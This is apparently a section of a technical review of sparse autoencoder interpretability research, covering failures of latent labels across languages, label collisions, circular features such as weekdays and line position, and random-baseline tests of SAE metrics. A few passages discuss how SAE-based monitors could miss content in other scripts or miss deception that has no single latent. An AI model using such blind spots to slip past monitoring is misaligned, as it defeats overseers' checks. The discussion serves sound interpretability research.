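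A latent labeled "political leaders" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence beginning "Hu encouraged developing countries", but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. A latent labeled "diseases and conditions" was active on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the Latin-script Serbian one.

These labels are wrong more about where the latents work than about which concept they track. At layer 53, the latents were still active on 65% of the Cyrillic sentences with the right meaning, compared with 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. So they track something that English, Russian and Serbian share, but less reliably in Serbian, and a label that only names the concept omits this. Karne worries that a monitor built on a latent for "violent content" could work well in every English test and still miss the same content in Serbian.

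Karne suspects the model's training text is the cause. In a large web crawl, about 40–45% of pages are mainly in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian, and most Serbian web text is probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, which is suggestive, but the versions also differ in other ways. For instance, Gemma's tokenizer splits Cyrillic Serbian into about 15% more tokens than Latin Serbian. Karne found that token counts explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but did not report the same check for misses.

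The pattern also appears in smaller models. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, latents missed Serbian 54% of the time and English paraphrases 6% of the time.

### How much of this is the label's fault

The fourfold figure needs careful reading because a pair entered the test only if the latent was active on the English original. The English paraphrase rewords that sentence, so its miss rate is bound to look low. Karne therefore treats the absolute gaps between languages as upper bounds. The ratio between the scripts is more reliable because neither Serbian version was used to choose the pairs.

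A sentence can also count as a miss without containing the labelled concept. Karne read 60 of the missed pairs and found that in 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the latent's top-activating examples. But the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label doesn't explain why the latent was active on the English version. In such cases the label misdescribes the latent in every language, which is a more ordinary fault than the one Karne set out to find.

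The labels hardly affect the ratio between the scripts, which was much the same when Karne kept every pair, whatever its label. With labels from Gemini instead of Claude, the ratio at layer 53 was 1.36. The experiment mainly measures how reliable the latents are, and the flaw in the labels is that they don't include this information.

We also don't know how the SAE represented the content of the missed sentences. A latent could be active on the Serbian word for "violin" but inactive by the full stop, and this would count as a miss. Karne notes that a more general latent may have been active instead. A narrower one could also have replaced it, as in absorption, which is more common at low L0. Karne tried a larger dictionary and a higher L0 only when measuring the overlap between whole sets of latents, so we don't know whether either would reduce the misses.

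### Latents that ignore texts like their own examples

Some latents fail a much easier test than translation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) checked whether latents respond to new text that closely resembles their own examples. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten more of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. Including the latent's label in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels are too general, so they left the labels out.

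In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages that their labels seem to cover, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer.

The failures came from the latents, not from poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. Human annotators rated 62 passages that had failed to activate the latent they were written for, mixed with real examples and passages written for other latents. The annotators didn't know which were which. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

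Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it rose with L0. Absorption would produce both trends, and Tian and colleagues treat it as a special case of low sensitivity. But Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to resist absorption, also lost sensitivity as they grew, so there may be other causes. The figures may also overstate the sensitivity of large dictionaries, because the test leaves out latents that are rare or need a long context, and at the largest size this excluded 79% of them.

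### One label for a hundred latents

A label can describe a latent correctly without distinguishing it from other latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that researchers who labeled 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

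Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits mean that someone who knows only the label typically still has about seven latents to choose from. The people who wrote the labels often knew more than they put in them. For example, their notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing and particular positions in a sentence.

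The usual label scores can't detect this problem because they test each latent separately. If two latents have the same label and are active on the same texts, they get the same score, which can be very high. McCann proposes, but did not run, a test that compares each latent with its neighbours. Suppose two latents, *f* and *g*, are often active together. The tester finds one text that activates only *f* and another that activates only *g*. A judge who has only *f*'s label must then say which text is more likely to activate *f*. A label that fits both latents equally well will score about 0.5, which is chance.

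The 82% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of latents. The most common labels are mostly about grammar, and the "plural nouns" latents come from 18 places in two models. If a model keeps a concept active through several layers, its latents in those layers can reasonably share a label. McCann expects labels written by language models to be even more repetitive, but did not measure this.

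### Testing, splitting and training labels

Some labels are too broad, and a few well-chosen test sentences can reveal this. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 as an agent that drafts four explanations from the ten examples that activate a latent most strongly. The agent then writes text to test each explanation, checks how active the latent is on that text, and keeps, revises or drops the explanation. For one latent in a Qwen3-4B transcoder (a close relative of an SAE), the standard label was negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found the latent inactive, and narrowed the label to "can't".

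To score a label, Han and colleagues had a model write sentences from the label alone, then measured the share that raised the latent above half its highest known value. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, this share rose from 30% with standard labels to 80% with the agent's labels. On existing text, the correlation between predicted and actual activity rose much less, from 0.65 to 0.70. The team tested only ten latents per layer, so the individual figures are rough.

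Other units respond to several concepts, so no single short label will fit them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) sort the passages that activate a unit most strongly into five groups by meaning and label each group. They score a label by how well the unit's activity distinguishes between text written from that label and ordinary text, with 0.5 as chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for a single label from OpenAI's original method. Having five attempts raises the score somewhat, since the best of five labels borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65, but it doesn't explain most of the gain.

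On SAE latents, the best of five labels scored no better than a single label based on both the latent's activating examples and its effect on the model's output. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, while on Gemma the best of the five scored 0.54 and the single label 0.58. The five labels for a Gemma latent also tended to resemble one another, which suggests that there was often little meaning to split among them.

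In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label a latent by its effect on the model's output. The method that needs the least compute multiplies the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each token, which shows the tokens that the latent promotes. One latent was active on text about competition in business and promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

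The labels were tested by steering Gemma 2 2B with a latent and asking a judge which of three sets of texts matched the latent's label. The judge chose correctly 49% of the time with ordinary labels and 57% with output-based ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Output-based labels were worse than ordinary ones at predicting what activates a latent. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did better on both tests than labels based on either kind alone, by 6 to 10 percentage points for Gemma.

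Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output-based descriptions to build prompts for "dead" latents. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents they sampled from SAEs trained on the activations passed between layers. However, most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so these latents may still never activate on ordinary text.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the more ambitious approach of training a model to write the labels. This explainer is a chat version of the model under study. The researchers add a latent's decoder direction to the explainer's activations and first train it to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then writes several candidate labels for each new latent, and another model writes text from each candidate. Further training teaches the explainer to prefer a candidate whose text strongly activates the latent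 over a plausible one whose text activates it less.

The trained explainer corrected some badly wrong labels. GPT-5 had described one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the explainer linked it to film titles containing "Hates", and text written from that label strongly activated the latent. In one layer of Llama, 58% of the sentences written from the explainer's labels activated their latent, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Much of that gain doesn't require special training, since labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 56%. The explainer's advantage over Claude was larger in one layer of Gemma 2 27B, at 54% to 44%.

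He and colleagues also measured a version of the problem McCann described, in which latents with dissimilar directions receive similar labels. In a sample of 2,000 Llama latents, the rate was 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% with the explainer's.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train an explainer that labels a latent from its decoder direction alone, which avoids running the model over a large corpus for every new SAE. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 80% of unseen latents, depending on how the team chose the test latents. At layer 53, the range was 25% to 52%. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, and Meng and colleagues warn that the explainer may have learned errors from its training labels.

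### When the latent itself is wrong

All these methods describe latents that already exist, and some could make a faulty latent look better than it is. In the worked example of absorption, the "starts with S" latent had exactly the right decoder direction, and only its encoder direction showed that it would ignore "short". An explainer that uses only the decoder direction would miss this fault. The method from He and colleagues does use activations in training, but it rewards a label for the strongest activation its texts produce. This favours labels that name a reliable trigger, and it can't show which relevant texts the latent ignores.

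An agent like Han and colleagues' could look for such gaps if told to test translations. Karne suggests giving the labelling model examples from several languages, or flagging latents that behave inconsistently on equivalent texts, but has not tried either. With a label such as "political leaders, less reliable in Cyrillic Serbian", anyone building a monitor would know not to rely on that latent for Cyrillic text. They would still need something that works there, such as other latents in the dictionary, an SAE trained on more Serbian, or a probe trained on Serbian examples.

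## Weekdays and line lengths: concepts that are not single directions

An SAE can also go wrong because of a concept's shape. Each latent has one direction, and its value measures only how strongly that direction is present. This suits a property like Arabic script, which a text either has or lacks. The days of the week fit less well because their order loops, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. If a model stores the days as points on a circle, no single direction can represent that order.

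### Seven days in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. A circle is an example. A point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values, so the two aren't independent, and most points need both coordinates. Latitude and longitude are two separate features if they vary independently, and dog breeds that never occur together can each have their own direction, so neither case qualifies.

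The team expected an SAE to cover such a feature with many latents pointing in similar directions, so they sorted GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they switched off all other latents, reconstructed the activations and plotted the result. In one cluster's plot, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order. The months formed a circle in a second plot, and the years of the twentieth century formed one in a third. The team first noticed these circles by eye, but all three clusters also ranked in the top 28 on an automatic score for irreducible features.

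GPT-2 almost always fails at questions like "Two days from Monday is", so the team instead tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered about 60% of them correctly, use the circle to do so. They moved the day name's activation to another day's point on the circle and set its components outside the circle's plane to their average values. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, a plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled prompts and carried over better to neighbouring layers.

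These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle. Engels and colleagues also concluded that the models use the circle for the arithmetic, but later work on Llama 3.1 8B points to a different method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18, while a circle for the answer appears only from about layer 22. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually gave the month question's total (14, or sometimes 114) and never a month. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12.

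The weekday circle is also probably not continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days might represent the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between them.

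Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven latents, one for each day, describe them fairly well, and someone who reads only the latents' labels misses little beyond the order of the days. But weekday names are separate words, which makes them an easier case for an SAE than a quantity that varies continuously.

### Covering a circle with latents

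Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE reconstructs that point with only one active latent. Latent activations can't be negative, so each latent covers an arc around its own direction. For a point at an angle δ from that direction, the best activation is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. With evenly spaced latents, the average squared errors are as follows.

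| Latents | Arc covered by each | Part of the year | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 3 months | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 6½ weeks | 0.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 15 days | 0.006 |

It takes 19 latents to get the average error below 0.01 and 58 to get it below 0.001. On the surface of a sphere, each tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as many latents.

Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can reproduce every point exactly if two can be active at once. But the sparsity penalty favours extra latents, as it does with "blue square". A point midway between two neighbouring directions requires a total activity of 1.41 from those two latents, but only 1 from a latent pointing straight at it.

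If 24 latents covered the year, one might activate only for dates in early March. Its top-activating examples would all contain such dates, so a labelling model would label it "early March", and the label would score well. The other 23 latents would get equally clear labels. But the boundaries between the latents come from the size of the dictionary, and none of the labels would show that the model stores the time of year as a single quantity.

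Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from such a circle. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) The loss kept falling slightly as they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 and then 24. They worry that an SAE could use its latents to cover common curves ever more finely and never represent rarer concepts.

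Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and covering a surface with *n* latents leaves a loss proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of *N* latents finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, both in line with the team's rough estimates, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only about fivefold.

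Michaud and colleagues' own experiments also give a reason to doubt that real dictionaries behave this way. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. GPT-2's weekday activations vary in both ways. But the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent, as in the example above, would gain from finer arcs at any distance from the centre. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents like this.

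### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs ten, the model should start a new line. To do this, it has to add up token lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the next word's length.

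The team used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They found dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell how they differed by reading the activating examples, because a reader doesn't notice that a word ends at the 45th character.

The team started with a single prompt and traced which latents led the model to predict a line break. One seemed to respond when the line was 35–55 characters long, and another when it was 45–65. To look for more, the team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew every token's position, and averaged each latent's activity at each position. Ten latents rose and fell smoothly, each over its own stretch of the line, and the stretches were longer further along. At most positions two were active, which suggested that together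 they covered a curve.

They then averaged the model's activations at each of the 150 positions, without using the dictionary. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation between these averages, and the positions formed a twisting curve within them. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Removing these six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Changing the count within them changed whether the model broke the line.

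Someone who read the ten labels separately would miss the curve, which makes the calculation simple to explain. The model represents line width on a similar curve. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. One can also describe the process as interactions between pairs of latents, such as "35–50 characters so far" with "previous line 40–60 characters", but this requires many pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call this burden a "complexity tax".

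The dictionary was still essential. The team had first tried probes and interventions without it and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model stores the current position and the line width separately. Probes can also be misleading, since one that assumed a single direction predicted the character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), even though the model stores the count on a curve.

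In dictionaries of different sizes, the latents covered very similar stretches of the curve. This is evidence that larger dictionaries will not divide curves ever more finely, although some latents did split by line width.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar latents in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One Llama latent was most active around the 62nd character, and the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive latents covered almost the whole line. Their automatic labels often sounded plausible but left out the connection with position.

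It isn't clear how far the finding extends to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They found curves covered by latents only for quantities the model could compute from the token itself. Results were messier for quantities that depended on several positions, which is puzzling because the character count in a line depends on many earlier tokens.

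### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect list of latents might not describe a model completely. The strong feature hypothesis, the view that such a list would be complete, holds only if everything a model represents has its own direction and people can understand each direction in isolation. There is good evidence that models store many concepts as directions, but no number of examples can show that they store everything that way.

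A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program might move knights correctly by using many separate heuristics, with no component that encodes the rule. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce, but nothing in them represents that goal. If a language model deceived people without explicitly representing deception, a search for a "deception" latent would fail however large the dictionary was.

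Other directions may be real but hard to interpret on their own. A loop counter in a computer program, for example, corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. The position latents in Haiku are a mild example, because the team understood their role only after studying the calculation that uses them.

These arguments matter more when a researcher uses an SAE to show that a model is safe by checking every latent, because that works only if all features are directions. A researcher looking for an example of a worrying feature needs only some features to be directions.

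A thought experiment shows how latents with clear labels could still misdescribe a model. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty use those variables to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers have no concept of a giraffe. Given suitable values for the fifty variables, they would draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in training, and a list of animals would not explain how.

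One reply is that this model does only one thing, while a language model does a huge number of things and needs only a few of them for any given token. The SAE's dictionary has to cover them all, so it may not have room for a thousand animals, and fifty latents for the underlying variables could use the space better. This is a reasonable defence of moderately sized SAEs, but it weakens as dictionaries grow.

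Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested an account in which models build representations from reusable parts. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations that could be either subject or object. A plain list of concepts needs 154 entries for these, and nothing links "actor as subject" to "actor as object". In their account, each word has a vector *f*, each grammatical role has a vector *r*, and the model multiplies them together and adds the results:

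h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃

Here ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. After a learned linear map, this formula explained over 90% of the variance in the embedding models tested and over 60% in the language models. SAEs constructed from the formula performed about as well as ordinary trained ones. So an SAE can perform well even when the representations have a structure it doesn't assume, although the sentences tested all had the same simple form.

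### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE divides a curve among many latents, the curve may still be recoverable from the group. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curved surface. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole surface. In shattering, each latent represents its own patch. In dilution, many overlapping latents represent the surface together, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it. In artificial data made from circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, capture was best at an L0 of about 4. Lower values led to shattering and higher ones to dilution.

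They then trained five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. All the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, but they needed far more latents to reconstruct a surface than the surface had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For years, some latents responded to every year with the same last digit, and others to particular decades.

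Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains other known problems. Two training runs may cover the same surface with different latents, and steering with a single latent may push the activation off the surface. Both explanations are plausible, and the first resembles what Gerasimov and colleagues found when they confined artificial features to a plane.

To find the groups, they recorded only whether each latent was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fitted a model of which latents are active together:

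p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The *h* terms account for how often each latent is active. *J* measures how strongly two latents are linked after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be, as with latents on different patches of a surface. A strongly positive or negative *J* suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

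On nine latents from three known concepts, *J* separated the groups clearly, while similarity between decoder directions did not. This is a reason to be cautious about the clustering method that found the weekday circle, though nine latents is a very small test. Applied to a whole dictionary, the new method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group the team had not been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

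The line-length results support the same reply. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech projected the activations onto the space spanned by the chosen latents, and the result traced nearly the same curve as the full activations. But the researchers chose those latents by measuring their response to position, so they already knew what the curve represented. Finding an unknown curve is harder. Bhalla and colleagues describe their method as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

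They would prefer a method that treats surfaces as basic units. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several designs that go beyond separate directions. Some work with whole subspaces or curved surfaces. Others use the order of the text, either by encouraging latents to change smoothly from token to token or by separating what the context makes predictable from what is new. Smoothness might suit a quantity like line position, which rises steadily until the line ends and then drops to zero, but it could blur a concept that appears on only one word.

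## Random baselines: dictionaries that score well without learning their directions

An SAE can miss concepts, mix them or split one across many latents, and its scores may hardly change. Those scores are easier to interpret if we know how high a dictionary that had learned very little would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this by training SAEs on artificial data with known features, then comparing ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with ones that had parts fixed at or near random values.

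### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

The team built the artificial data from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data on two settings that researchers normally have to guess. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's decoder direction.

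In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

When all features were equally frequent, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. When feature frequencies varied, all four types explained about 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The pattern was similar in Claude 3 Sonnet.

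A rough calculation shows why 71% is weak evidence. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the best match among 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about a third, so it accounts for about a ninth of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 successive choices removed a ninth of what was left, less than 10% would remain. A large dictionary can therefore reconstruct a vector quite well from directions unrelated to how the vector was made.

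The test is harsh in one respect, because its active features may interfere with each other more than Gemma's do. If a feature's strength is estimated by measuring how far the activation points along its direction, the other active features add noise. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, that noise is about 0.45, and around 40 inactive features will look as strong as a typical active one. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be only about 0.26 if those features also had random directions. But the TopK SAE still reached 99.9% on the test, so an SAE can find the right directions even in data this crowded, at least when all features are equally common.

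Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it strictly limits how many latents can be active on each input, which allows fewer alternative descriptions. But TopK's success can depend heavily on this limit, *k*. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when *k* rose from 20 to 50.

The artificial features also occurred independently, which real concepts don't. On SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and form hierarchies, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK did best. At a *k* of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three types. Those three still explained 77% to 84% of the variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports averages of 0.56 to 0.79 for trained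 SAEs on the same benchmark, but it uses a different rule for matching latents to features. The two papers' recovery rates are therefore hard to compare, although both show a gap between reconstruction and recovery.

### Three dictionaries with frozen parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma or Llama, so Korznikov and colleagues built three deliberately constrained SAEs for each model and compared their scores with those of an ordinary SAE.

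The frozen decoder baseline has fixed random decoder directions, while its encoder trains normally. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The frozen encoder baseline has fixed random encoder directions, which largely determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

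The tests used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents. For the label score, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to predict which passages activated each latent. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures that latent's accuracy as a classifier.

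Causal editing replaces some of one word's latent values with another word's. For example, an edit that replaces part of "Paris" with part of "Tokyo" should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

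| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's abstract, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline, with the 0.69 from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder. The abstract doesn't specify which baseline scored 0.87, but the closest figure in the main text is 0.88, for the soft-frozen decoder.

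No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing because it would leave every other fact unchanged, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than making no edit.

The same floor explains the results on layer 19 of Gemma, where trained SAEs and baselines all scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The scores are similar because the test doesn't work at that layer, so Shi and colleagues treat layer 12 as the informative comparison.

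Across both models and all three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The differences on probing and editing were often small.

### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any particular feature. But a latent can move to

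new direction = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (feature)

This still has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, as the rule requires, and now has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Each latent can therefore learn a good deal about any one feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to point exactly at a given feature is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. That is correct, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature could still be useful for editing. Their results suggest that the latents' freedom to move matters. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with any feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and explained variance fell from 79% to 69%. With no movement at all, the editing score was 0.56 and explained variance was 43%.

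The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about Gemma, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to match how real activations vary. With directions drawn uniformly, the probing score was 0.67 instead of 0.69.

The encoder of a frozen-decoder SAE still trains freely. Label scores and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A good score for such an SAE is evidence that a latent can track a concept without a well-chosen decoder direction. This matters for steering, which uses that direction.

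Of the three baselines, the frozen encoder is the cleanest test of this, because training can't change the direction a latent responds to. Even so, about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, and a single latent reached 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can reach such a score through size alone. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will happen to be more active on, say, sports news than on other news, and the test picks the best one.

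Ordinary training also leaves directions near their starting points for some time. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 80% after 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. Someone who judged the SAE by reconstruction at that point would have thought its training was nearly finished.

A summary on the Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* says the finding shows that SAEs fail to reliably decompose a network's internals. The revised paper calls it a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The results support this narrower claim. Two dictionaries can get the same score either because they are equally good or because the test doesn't measure the difference between them. The artificial data show that explained variance, at least, often fails to distinguish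 a good dictionary from a bad one.

### Transformers with random weights

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread as the trained weights. Some of the randomised models kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others had random ones.

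In many settings, the latents of a randomised model, which has learned nothing about text, had label scores close to those from the trained model. The gap was smaller in larger models. Reconstruction scores were often similar as well.

Heap and colleagues also took the fully trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. Label scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore required each token to have a consistent vector, but did not require the model to be trained.

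This makes sense because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a token's embedding can remain detectable many layers later. An SAE can then learn a latent that is active only on the token "file". The labelling model describes it as the word "file", and the judging model predicts its activity almost perfectly from that label. The label is correct, but it describes the input text rather than anything the model computed from it.

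Text may also supply structure beyond single tokens. Suppose the input vector *x* is already a sum of a few directions from a large set, for example because related words have related embeddings. In the notation used for SAEs, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same, so the output is still a sparse sum and an SAE can still find its parts. Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed data through small random networks with ReLU. SAEs could usually describe the outputs more sparsely than the inputs for a given explained variance, so random networks may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues did not establish whether preserving or adding this structure matters more in the random Pythia models.

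Korznikov and colleagues restrict what the SAE can learn about a trained model, while Heap and colleagues train an SAE without that restriction on a model that has learned no features. SAEs can get good label scores in both cases, so a good score can't show that the SAE found the model's features or that the model learned any.

### Single-token latents

Some researchers thought the result mainly showed a weakness in the scoring method. In a forum discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that the three sample latents from the random models each responded to a single token, which is the easiest kind of latent to label. Another was willing to bet that latents from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models.

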